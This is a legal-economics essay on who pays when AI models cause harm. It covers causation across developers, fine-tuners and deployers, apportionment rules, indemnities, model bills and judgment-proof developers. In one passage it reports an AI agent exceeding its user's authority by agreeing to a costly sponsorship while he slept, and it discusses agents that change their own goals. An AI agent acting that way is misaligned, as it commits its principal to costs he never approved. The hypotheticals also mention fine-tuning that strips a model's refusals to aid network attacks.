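A frontier developer licenses its model to a small company, which fine-tunes it (trains it further for a special purpose) to find security holes and removes most of its refusals in the process. A deployer builds the fine-tuned model into a service that tests customers' networks. One customer, an IT contractor, leaves his password on a public website. A criminal finds it, uses the service to attack a hospital and locks the hospital's records for nine days. The hospital loses $60 million, and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital.

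### From the developer to the criminal

The criminal is liable, but he is probably abroad or broke, so the hospital and the patient's family will seek compensation from the other four. To get it, they must prove that a defendant's carelessness was both a but-for cause and a proximate cause, meaning one the law treats as close enough to the harm to carry liability.

| Party | Possible wrong | But-for cause? | Proximate cause? |
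|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Licensed the model without checking the fine-tuner's plans | Only if a check would have stopped the licence or the change | Disputed; more likely if it knew the refusals would go |
| Fine-tuner | Removed the refusals | Yes, if the original model would have refused | Probably, because refusals exist to prevent criminal use |
| Deployer | Let customers test networks they did not own | Yes, if a check on ownership would have stopped the attack | Probably, because the check exists to prevent this kind of attack |
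| Contractor | Exposed his password | No, if the criminal could simply have bought a subscription | Perhaps, but he may owe the hospital no duty of care |
| Criminal | Attacked on purpose | Yes | Yes |

Several parties can pass the but-for test at once, because an attack may need all of them. But a negligence claimant has to show that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm, which is harder than showing that the defendant's product did. If the developer skipped a round of safety tests, the hospital must prove that the tests would have exposed the danger, and that the developer would then have changed the model or withheld it. Weil counts the difficulty of proving this for opaque models as a reason for strict liability.

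Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks Weil overlooks how flexible judges are about causation. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) relies on *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 case in which Navy medical staff told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug and she developed a fatal lung disease. The appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Juries also usually decide carelessness and causation together, so strong proof of one can make up for weak proof of the other. This flexibility helps the hospital most in its claim against the deployer, because the deployer's missing safeguard had an obvious purpose.

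The hospital could also argue that the developer should never have released the model. Weil doubts that a court would consider this, but Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. If a court accepted the same argument about a model, causation would be much easier to prove, because the fine-tuner would have had nothing to modify without the release.

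Proximate cause depends mainly on whether the harm was foreseeable, which can depend on how specifically the harm is described. A developer could easily foresee that somebody would use its model to attack a hospital, but not that a thief would use a contractor's account to get in through one particular server. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, wants courts to use the general description when a model pursues goals that nobody gave it. Developers know about that problem and sell the models anyway, and they could almost always escape liability if they had to foresee the exact failure. Abungu (2026) would let judges use broad, claimant-friendly categories to decide whether a duty of care exists, but would have them examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause, so that liability does not spread too far.

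The developer's best argument is that a criminal came between its conduct and the harm. Courts generally reject this defence if the danger of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed a newspaper employee, his widow sued the government, and Florida's supreme court ruled that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. But courts have also ruled that car dealers need not find out whether their customers have driving licences. How a judge treats the developer will depend heavily on whether the judge sees a frontier model as more like anthrax or more like a car.

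In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) expect states to disagree about whether developers are liable for crimes that others commit with their models, as they do about guns. Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling a crime that it could reasonably have foreseen. Some require the crime to have been especially foreseeable, and others may not impose liability even then. The precautions that leading developers take against misuse will help claimants show that the companies foresaw it, though the novelty of the risks may weaken the claimants' case.

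A developer is less likely to be held liable if its customer looked trustworthy. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases and then misdiagnoses a patient. He doubts that any court would make the original developer pay unless the developer had some reason to distrust the university. In the hospital case, an email in which the fine-tuner announced that it would remove the model's refusals could therefore help the claimants more than any amount of evidence about the model.

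Even if the claimants prove causation, they may not recover all their losses. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, which could defeat much of the hospital's claim but not the claim for the patient's death.

### Rules for shared and uncertain causes

If a jury finds several parties responsible for the same injury, how much each must pay depends on the liability rule. Suppose the jury assigns 70% of the fault for the hospital attack to the criminal, 20% to the deployer and 10% to the developer. If each party owes only its own share, the deployer pays $12 million, the developer pays $6 million, and the claimants lose the criminal's $42 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the whole $60 million from the developer, which may then try to recover the others' shares from them.

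Many states have restricted joint and several liability, and Florida abolished it for most negligence cases in 2006. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that judges often follow, supports it when a defendant carelessly failed to guard against a particular crime, a situation that matters for AI. That defendant is liable for the criminal's share of the damages as well as its own.

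All this assumes that the claimant can prove what each party contributed, but courts have made exceptions where she cannot. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case in California's supreme court, two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun the pellet came from. Each hunter was equally likely to have fired it, so neither would have paid under the ordinary rule. The court made both liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his. This rule, called alternative liability, normally requires the claimant to sue everyone who might have caused the injury and to show that all of them acted wrongfully.

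*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, from the same court in 1980, concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and most of the daughters could not find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. The court did not apply the *Summers* rule, because the company responsible might not be among those sued. It instead let a claimant sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each maker would owe the same share of the damages as it had of the market, unless it could prove it had not made the pills the claimant's mother took.

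Under proportional liability, a defendant pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. American courts use this rule mainly when a doctor's mistake has reduced a patient's chance of recovery. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), doctors failed to diagnose a stomach cancer when the patient still had a 37.5% chance of survival, and Massachusetts's highest court upheld an award of 37.5% of the full damages. The court limited its decision to medical malpractice. Britain's House of Lords applied a similar idea to several defendants in *Barker v Corus* (2006), requiring each employer that had exposed a worker to asbestos to pay according to how much it had added to his risk. Within months, Parliament restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma, the cancer at issue in the case.

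### Three developers and one attack

Suppose attackers disable a city's water system and cause $900 million of damage. Police learn that the attackers had accounts with three developers, A, B and C, and that a chatbot gave them the one step they could not work out themselves. The conversations are gone. Experts test preserved copies of the three models and estimate a 20% chance that the answer came from A, a 35% chance that it came from B and a 45% chance that it came from C. A has the best safeguards. It also has 60% of the market, while B has 30% and C has 10%.

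If all three chatbots had given the same working answer, none would be a but-for cause, since either of the others would have been enough. Courts solved this problem long ago by treating each fire as a cause when separate fires merge and burn down a house. The case is harder if only one chatbot helped and nobody knows which.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Part of the social gain that C receives if it makes its model safer |
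|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof, more likely than not | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Alternative liability, split equally | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million | 33% |
| Market share | $540 million | $270 million | $90 million | 10% |
| Proportional liability | $180 million | $315 million | $405 million | 100% |
| Joint and several liability, shared by probability, if C has only $75 million | $300 million | $525 million | $75 million | 8% |

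The last column follows from a short calculation. Let p be the yearly chance that C's model gives decisive help to such an attack, r the chance that one of its rivals' models does, and H the harm. If C pays a fixed share s of the damages whoever was responsible, its expected bill is:

expected payment = s × (p + r) × H

If C lowers p by Δp, society saves Δp × H but C saves only s × Δp × H. Under proportional liability, C expects to pay p × H, so C also saves the full Δp × H.

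Suppose the yearly chance is 0.2% for A, 0.35% for B and 0.45% for C, and C could halve its chance for $1 million a year. Society would gain about $2 million a year. C would gain all of that under proportional liability, but about $675,000 under alternative liability and $200,000 under market share, so it would pay for the precaution only under proportional liability. Under ordinary proof, C would have no reason to act, even though everyone knows that one of the three companies supplied the help.

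Joint and several liability changes who bears a shortfall. If all three developers can pay, they end up paying the same amounts as under proportional liability. When C has only $75 million, A and B must cover the missing $330 million, whereas under proportional liability the victims would go without it. C's incentive to take care is equally weak under both rules. A and B have more reason to worry about C, but they can do little about a competitor's safeguards. The rule works better in the hospital case, because a developer chooses its business customers and can refuse the careless ones.

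C might avoid alternative liability if A proves that it took reasonable care. B and C can then argue that the decisive answer may have come from a company that did nothing wrong, so *Summers* does not apply. Strict liability would remove this argument, because taking care would no longer excuse A.

Proportional liability creates the best incentives in theory, but it requires credible probabilities. The experts in the example could produce them only because all three developers had kept old versions of their models. Ramakrishnan points out that scarce evidence about how people use open-weight models gives a developer a reason to choose open release even when it is riskier. Under negligence, the risk that a jury will condemn that choice discourages it, but strict liability provides no such deterrent.

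None of these rules deals well with attackers who can switch models. If A refuses to help and the attackers get the same answer from C, A's expected liability falls but society is no safer. C's expected liability rises, though, which may eventually persuade C to refuse too.

### Why market share fits AI models badly

Market-share liability worked in *Sindell* because the companies' pills were alike. A company that sold a tenth of the DES probably caused about a tenth of the injuries, so over many lawsuits each company would pay for roughly the harm it had done. In the water-system example, C sells a tenth of the chatbot subscriptions but accounts for almost half of the danger. Under market-share liability, A would pay most of the damages, even though it has the best safeguards.

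Lior nevertheless thinks the doctrine suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry and use similar methods, some injuries may take years to appear, and the threat of paying for a rival's harm would encourage companies to document their own products. She acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to extend it beyond DES. New York's highest court refused to apply it to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not interchangeable and makers marketed them differently. AI models differ at least as much, and developers work to create the difference that matters most for liability, which is how readily a model helps a criminal.

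Measuring the market would also be difficult. A court could count subscribers, revenue or the amount of text that each model produced, and might get a different ranking from each measure. For example, an open-weight model may have millions of copies and no sales.

Wisconsin's supreme court adopted a more flexible version in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), a case about lead paint. It allowed a claim against pigment makers whose products were not identical and left the jury to consider how much each had contributed to the risk. The state's legislature later restricted the rule. Applied to AI, the court's version would be close to proportional liability and would likewise require evidence about each model.

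### Harms with no decisive act

Some harms come from many small contributions, none of which was necessary for the harm. Suppose that 75 investment funds use AI trading agents, with 25 agents built on each of three developers' models. Prices dip, all 75 agents sell within seconds, and the market crashes, though 40 sellers would have been enough to cause the crash. If any one developer's agents had not sold, the other 50 would still have caused the crash, so none of the three models was a but-for cause. No developer's 25 agents could have caused the crash alone either, so the simple version of the merging-fires rule does not apply.

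The Restatement would partly solve this by letting a court treat a contribution as a cause if it belonged to a set of contributions large enough to produce the harm. But the investors would still need to show what each developer did wrong, even though every sale may have been sensible by itself. Most of their losses would also be purely financial, which makes recovery harder, so the developers would probably pay nothing under current law.

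A single instruction can also produce many agents. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy huge amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, did not know about the copying, and had little ability to supervise it. The developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool with many legitimate uses.

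Slow damage is even harder to bring to court. Suppose coding assistants from several companies make software slightly less secure, and the number of data breaches rises by 10% over five years as a result. The chance that an assistant was responsible for any particular breach is about 9% (10 in 110), well below one half, so the assistants' developers owe nothing for the extra breaches. Proportional liability would make them pay 9% of every loss, but few victims would sue for 9% of a modest loss unless they could join a class action.

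State governments might sue over such harm as a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. This lets a court consider the total damage instead of one victim at a time. States and cities used the theory against opioid companies, which agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion. But courts may reject it. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law should not cover the sale of a lawful product.

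### How contracts move the burden

The hospital never signed the developer's contracts, so they cannot take away its claim, but they can change who pays in the end. A disclaimer withdraws promises about how well the model works. A cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. An indemnity requires one party to cover the other's legal costs and damages.

Suppose the hospital sues only the deployer, against which it has the best evidence, and wins $60 million. The deployer wants the developer to share the cost, but their contract caps the developer's liability at the past year's fees, which were $200,000. The developer then pays a third of one percent of the harm, however much its model contributed to it.

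If the hospital sues the developer instead, an indemnity from the deployer lets the developer recover what it pays, but only up to what the deployer can afford. If the deployer is worth $5 million, the developer still bears $55 million. Indemnities from small customers therefore do little to protect a developer from the cost of a catastrophe, but an indemnity from a large bank or cloud company could remove much of the developer's reason to take care.

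Anthropic's terms include indemnities in both directions. In commercial terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, the company promises to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of its services, or the output, violates somebody's intellectual property rights. That would help a customer sued by a novelist, but not one sued by a hospital over a break-in. In the other direction, ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification of Anthropic Parties* records that people who use Claude.ai agree to cover the company's losses from any breach or alleged breach of the terms. The site found similar clauses on 233 of the 352 platforms it follows, so Anthropic is not unusual.

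Moving liability to a deployer can make sense. The deployer in the hospital case knew its customers and could have checked which networks they owned. But it could not retrain the model or inspect the developer's safety tests, and a contract that makes the deployer pay all the damages leaves the developer with little reason to improve the model or the tests.

### Bills that keep the developer in the case

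The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill exempts deployers, but a second model bill from the institute, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, does not. It treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. If a defective model causes harm, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause is jointly and severally liable. A defendant that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others. Courts would set each party's share according to its causal role, its part in the defect, what it knew about the model's risks, and how close it was to the harm.

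A developer could avoid liability as a manufacturer only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model, that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen the alteration, and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would a change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. Companies that release open-weight models would therefore find it hard to avoid liability, since removing such models' refusals is a well-known practice. In the hospital case, the developer would probably remain a manufacturer alongside the fine-tuner.

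The bill also cancels any promise by another party in the chain to indemnify the developer. It is less clear about liability caps. One clause voids contract terms that "waive, limit, or predetermine the forum or governing law for claims", and a court could read this as covering all limits on claims or only limits on where the case is heard and under which law. On the narrow reading, the $200,000 cap in the example might survive, though legislators could remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence.

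Joint liability would give the hospital a solvent defendant and give the developer a reason to vet its customers. It might also lead developers to refuse small businesses that could not pay their share of a judgment. The bill would not help much with the three-developer attack, because it covers everyone in the chain behind one model, and the victims must first show which model caused the harm. The bill does require developers to keep safety records and logs for six years, and it lets a court draw conclusions against a company that fails to produce them.

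The AI LEAD Act, the Senate's product-liability bill, is designed to keep deployers out of cases that mainly concern the developer. As Stone explains, a deployer can ask the court to dismiss the claims against it if the developer is available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. The deployer must stay in the case if it is liable for its own conduct, such as misusing the system on purpose or modifying it substantially without permission. The bill also makes terms in user agreements unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably restrict the developer's liability.

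This would spare a small business from defending a lawsuit over a model it could not have fixed. But a developer can become insolvent during a case. A company with $2 billion may look solvent when the first hospital sues and be bankrupt by the time the fiftieth has won. If the court has dismissed the deployers by then and cannot bring them back, the later victims will have lost their second source of payment.

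### Dividing responsibility between people and agents

Legal scholars have also proposed ways to decide how much of an agent's behaviour to attribute to its user and how much to its developer. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) starts with a businessman who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to contact people but had never seen a plan that included paying for sponsorship.

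Yao would examine the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from the user's task. If the user controls each step, ordinary product law applies. If the user and the agent plan together, Yao borrows from the rules for contractors and professional advisers, which depend on who controlled the work and who relied on whose expertise. If the agent changes its own goals without checking with the user, Yao compares it to a delivery driver who leaves his route for an errand of his own. Employers generally do not pay for accidents on such a detour. In the AI case, strict product liability could then make the developer pay.

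Lior rejects the comparison with the errant driver. She argues that an AI agent has no errands of its own, because people built it to carry out tasks, so whoever directs it is responsible for everything it does. If the developer and the user both had meaningful control, she would make them jointly and severally liable. Under Yao's approach, the user could escape liability when the agent strays, while under Lior's he may be liable for an act he never imagined. California's AB 316 stops developers and users from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence, but does not specify how they should divide the damages.

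Mukherjee and Chang would draw a causal map of the developers, fine-tuners, deployers, users and AI systems involved. They would use an agent's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. Its goals would be a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences would be a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards would help show how much care those people took. Such a map could help a jury follow the hospital case, but it would not show which of three chatbots had helped the attackers if the conversations no longer existed.

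Yao's method also requires a good log, and even a complete log may omit the decisions that matter most. The log of the hospital attack would contain the criminal's commands and each step the agent took. But the developer's liability could depend on what it knew about the fine-tuner when it granted the licence months earlier.

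## Would a developer that cannot pay in full still take care?

If a court orders the right developer to pay for all the harm, but the award is larger than the company is worth, the victims lose whatever the company can't pay. The developer may also have taken less care years earlier, because it knew it could lose only what it had.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) begins with someone who has $30,000 and might cause a $100,000 accident. That person will treat it like a $30,000 accident, because they lose the same amount either way. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, calls people and firms judgment-proof when they cannot pay the full damages. They take too little care and engage in dangerous activities too often. For example, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running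 it safely.

Let x be the amount that a firm spends on care and p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. H is the harm and A the firm's assets, as before. Society and a strictly liable firm with too few assets want to minimise different totals:

society: x + p(x) × H

firm: x + p(x) × A

A firm that cannot pay in full saves less from each dollar it spends on care, so it stops spending sooner. In Shavell's model, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and a richer firm takes more. A firm that cannot pay in full also has little reason to buy insurance. If a man with $30,000 in assets insured himself for a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses that he could otherwise leave to his victims.

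### Why negligence may require fewer assets

Judgment-proof firms take more care under negligence than under strict liability, according to Shavell. The $150 million precaution shows why. By cutting the yearly chance of the $500 billion loss from 0.4% to 0.2%, it halves the developer's expected bill under strict liability. Under negligence it removes the whole bill, because a developer that took due care owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. If courts always catch a careless developer, and A is less than H, the yearly gain from the precaution is:

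strict liability: 0.2% × A

negligence: 0.4% × A

Under strict liability, the developer still needs $75 billion of assets to have a reason to buy the precaution, but under negligence it needs only $37.5 billion. With $50 billion, it would buy the precaution only under negligence.

The gap is wider for precautions that remove only a little of the risk. If the same $150 million lowered the chance from 0.4% to 0.36%, society would still gain $200 million a year. A strictly liable developer would buy the precaution only if it had at least $375 billion, but under negligence $37.5 billion would still be enough.

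This advantage depends on the court knowing what due care was. Shavell assumes that courts set the standard at the efficient level and apply it correctly. Suppose instead that a court finds a careless developer negligent with probability d, and wrongly finds a careful one negligent with probability e. The developer will buy the original precaution if:

(d × 0.4% − e × 0.2%) × A ≥ $150 million

If courts are equally accurate with careful and careless developers, the assets needed are:

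| How often courts judge care correctly | Assets needed under negligence |
|---|---|
| Always | $37.5 billion |
| 80% of the time | $54 billion |
| Two-thirds of the time | $75 billion |
| 60% of the time | $94 billion |
| Half the time | $150 billion |

Negligence therefore loses its advantage if courts are right less than two-thirds of the time. I doubt they would do much better than that on a question such as how many weeks of testing a new model needed, which the laboratories themselves disagree about.

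Courts may also err mostly in one direction. A jury in a case involving thousands of deaths might find any developer negligent, however careful it was. Negligence then works like strict liability, and the threshold returns to $75 billion. A court that defers to industry practice might excuse a developer for skipping a precaution that its rivals also skip. The developer then has no legal reason to take that precaution, however rich it is.

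*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. Shavell's model instead treats care as a non-monetary effort. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money anyway, so spending it on safety is effectively cheaper. But this discount is tiny for a rare catastrophe. At a 0.2% yearly chance, it lowers the strict-liability threshold in the example from $75 billion to $74.85 billion, still far above the threshold for negligence with accurate courts.

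### Whether to release the model at all

Negligence does worse on Shavell's other problem, whether to engage in the activity. Suppose a model would earn its developer $600 million a year, and these earnings equal its value to society. Even with the precaution, releasing it costs society $1.15 billion a year ($150 million for the precaution and $1 billion in expected harm), so society would be better off without the model.

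A strictly liable developer with $100 billion would still release the model, because it expects a profit of $250 million after paying $150 million for the precaution and an expected $200 million in damages. Under negligence, it would pay only for the precaution.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability: buys the precaution? | Strict liability: releases if the model earns more than | Negligence: buys the precaution? | Negligence: releases if the model earns more than |
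|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | No | $80 million | No | $80 million |
| $50 billion | No | $200 million | Yes | $150 million |
| $100 billion | Yes | $350 million | Yes | $150 million |
| $500 billion or more | Yes | $1.15 billion | Yes | $150 million |

Only a strictly liable developer that could pay the whole $500 billion would make the right decision about release. Weil's rule makes developers consider whether to release a system at all, but a developer with $100 billion will release many systems that society should reject.

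### Liability compared with regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for governments choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the companies could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued for it, and how much each system costs to run. Companies' better knowledge favours liability. Inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit favour regulation, because an agency can require a precaution before anyone is hurt, regardless of the company's assets.

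These last two considerations are the report's solvency and attribution assumptions. For a $5 million fraud by an AI agent, the developer can easily pay and probably understands its agent better than any official does, so liability looks attractive if the victim can prove her case. In a $500 billion catastrophe, the developer still knows more than officials do, but it has less reason to act on that knowledge if it would bear only a fifth of the loss.

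Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and liability is diluted. A rule can require basic precautions from every developer, while the threat of damages gives richer developers a reason to do more. But as Shavell points out in the 1986 paper, following a safety rule doesn't make a company pay for the harm that remains. The company may therefore still release too many dangerous systems unless the regulator can also forbid a release.

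### What happened when Texas drillers had to post bonds

The best evidence that judgment-proof companies behave as Shavell predicted comes from oil and gas. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so it doesn't leak into groundwater. A small operator can instead go out of business and leave an "orphan" well for the state to plug.

Texas passed a law in 2001 that required all operators to provide a financial guarantee for these costs, usually a bond. Premiums depended on an operator's finances and safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). Operators had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, starting in March 2002, and they could not choose a later date because the state had already assigned their renewal months. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this gradual introduction to study what happened when bankruptcy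 became a less effective way to avoid the costs.

According to Boomhower's online appendix, 28.3% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. The rate among the largest fifth hardly changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. Orphan wells per lease fell by 65%, and violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

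Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped. The rule therefore seems to have affected both care and activity, as the theory predicts. The evidence is stronger for production than for blowouts, because Boomhower could compare the production of small firms that had bonds with that of small firms that didn't have them yet. For blowouts he had only statewide totals. Louisiana's figures make it less likely that some national change explains the fall in blowouts, but they are noisier.

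A frontier developer with $100 billion facing a $500 billion loss is in much the same position as the small drillers, despite being far larger. Boomhower estimates very roughly that an orphan well does $120,000 of damage, which is more than four years' revenue for a firm in the smallest fifth. The large drillers, whose violations hardly changed, are a worse comparison because they could already afford to plug their wells.

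The remedy applies to AI less well than the diagnosis does. Bond issuers could study the records of thousands of wells before setting a price, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. If a bond requirement drove out a small driller, a larger and safer one could take over its leases, but no company is large enough to pay for every catastrophe that a frontier model might cause. Bonds also did not solve the problem permanently in Texas, which has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026).

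Texas can collect its clean-up costs from an insolvent driller before secured lenders get anything, as Boomhower notes in his appendix. Without such a priority, a firm could pledge all its property to lenders and leave nothing for victims. People injured by an AI model would normally rank behind secured lenders, so a developer with $100 billion of assets and $60 billion of secured debt has only $40 billion to lose, which is below the $75 billion threshold.

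### Moving the danger into another company

A rich company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with little money. If the subsidiary fails, the parent normally loses only its investment. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay, but generally only if the parent has abused the arrangement, for example by using the subsidiary for fraud.

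The US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* gave economists a chance to measure the effect of this protection. Some federal appeals courts had made a parent company pay to clean up a subsidiary's toxic waste if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. The Supreme Court rejected those tests and made a parent pay only if a court pierced the corporate veil or the parent had operated the polluting facility itself. The decision changed the law in only about half of the country, because the other appeals courts already used a narrow test.

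Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of states from 1994 to 2003. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, and they made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals. Where parents gained protection, ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% relative to the other plants over the next five years. The plants didn't produce measurably more, but they made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. The effects were concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay, which supports Shavell's explanation.

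I think this study is better evidence about AI developers than the Texas one, because many of the parent companies were large and public, with lawyers and professional managers. These companies reduced their safety efforts when a court reduced their liability. However, the change was modest, and chemical waste accumulates visibly and predictably. A developer deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that has never happened has much less evidence to guide it.

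Running AI agents through a subsidiary could greatly weaken a developer's incentive to take care, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a technology group worth $1 trillion runs its agents through a subsidiary that has $5 billion. The $150 million precaution is worth $1 billion a year to the group if the whole group is strictly liable, but only $10 million a year if just the subsidiary's money is at risk.

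Companies can also leave dangerous work to unrelated firms. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied work that causes disease many years later, which gives companies plenty of time to get their assets out of reach. They linked changes in liability rules to substantial changes in the entry of small firms into risky sectors of the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and interpreted this as evidence that large companies were handing dangerous tasks to small ones. This evidence of motive is indirect, since a company may also use a contractor because it is cheaper or more skilled.

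Oil shipping shows the motive more directly. When Congress was about to remove limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, Shell announced that it would send less oil to the United States in its own ships. A Texas trader offered, for at least ten cents a barrel, to own refiners' oil while it was at sea and so bear the liability. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that the share of ocean-going tankers in American trade whose owners had only one ship rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991. Those two figures don't show how much of the rise came before the law.

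Similar transfers are still common in oil and gas. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, examined hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-revenue wells were especially likely to change hands and tended to go to firms with lower revenues. After a transfer, wells produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged.

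A frontier model would be harder to get rid of than an old well, because the dangerous model is also the developer's most valuable asset. The developer could more easily hand over the riskiest uses by licensing the model to a small company that runs autonomous agents and has few assets. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill would discourage this, because the developer would remain liable. A corporate group could still put training in a separate subsidiary that rents its chips and owns little except the model. After a catastrophe, the group would lose the model but perhaps not its other assets.

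### Future profits, reputation and managers' own stakes

One objection to Shavell's model is that it counts only the assets a firm has now. If a successful AI company went bankrupt, its owners would also lose the large profits they expect in future. A developer with $30 billion of cash and equipment might have a stock-market value of $300 billion. Its shareholders stand to lose the full $300 billion, so the precaution is worth $600 million a year to them under strict liability, even though victims might never collect more than $30 billion. Liability can therefore still deter a developer that cannot pay for all the harm it causes.

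Van ’t Veld and colleagues included these future profits in their model by capping a firm's losses at its market value. Even with this higher limit, they found that the firm takes too little care if the worst accident would cost more than that value. In the example, $600 million is easily enough to justify this precaution. But society gains $1 billion, so the developer would still refuse some costlier precautions that are worth having.

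Expected profits also give companies in trouble the least reason to take care. A developer that is running out of money may be worth almost nothing unless its next release succeeds, so it has little to lose by taking a risk. Akey and Appel found that pollution rose mainly at plants whose parent companies were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities.

Reputation can deter a developer even when courts don't. Suppose that the public blames the developer for a catastrophe, but a judge dismisses the claims because the victims cannot prove carelessness. Customers may leave anyway. If R is the value that the company loses in such cases, the yearly gain from a precaution under strict liability becomes:

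private gain = Δp × [q × min(H, A) + (1 − q) × R]

In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion and a 50% chance of liability refused to buy the precaution. It will now buy it if R is at least $50 billion, or half the company's value. But R can't exceed A, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, and damages that bankrupt it leave nothing more to lose. Reputation can therefore compensate for weak courts but not for a lack of assets. A developer that is certain to be held strictly liable but has only $50 billion will refuse the precaution however much it values its reputation. Reputation also gives developers no reason to take care if nobody discovers whose model was involved.

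R may well be fairly small when the victims are strangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that markets discipline companies much better for accidents that hurt their own customers than for catastrophes that hurt bystanders. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in finding gaps that insurance could fill, but the reasoning is sound. If a chatbot helps someone attack a distant city, customers for whom it still works well have no selfish reason to leave. Trout also expects an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to damage the whole industry's reputation, in which case the developer responsible would bear only part of the loss.

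The pollution study tests the argument that companies will take care in order to protect their future profits and reputations. Publicly traded companies usually have plenty of both to protect, yet pollution rose particularly strongly at plants they owned after *Bestfoods*. The extra pollution may have been too small or obscure for customers to notice, so the finding doesn't prove that reputation gives companies too little reason to prevent a disaster. But it suggests that large companies' concern for their reputations is a poor substitute for liability in the everyday decisions that determine their safety.

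Managers' shareholdings don't raise the limit either. A founder who owns 10% of a company would lose 10% of its value in a bankruptcy, but also pays 10% of the cost of every precaution, and so faces the same calculation as any other shareholder. Stock options can further weaken the incentive to take care, because they gain value when the share price rises and become worthless whether the company does badly or collapses. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came from companies whose executives' pay rewarded a volatile share price. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, found that companies' responses to the risk of large liabilities were related to how much stock their managers held.

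The rarity of catastrophes adds to the problem, because few executives who skip the precaution will experience a disaster and learn from it. A chief executive who skips it throughout a five-year term saves the company $750 million and raises the chance of a catastrophe in that time from about 1% to about 2%. The executive will very probably leave with higher profits and no disaster.

Some managers will take care because they don't want to kill people or because the catastrophe might kill them too, and liability adds nothing to those motives. Shavell also considers prison, which can deter people who would accept the loss of their company, although he warns that criminal punishment is costly for society.

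## How large a loss could today's frontier developers pay?

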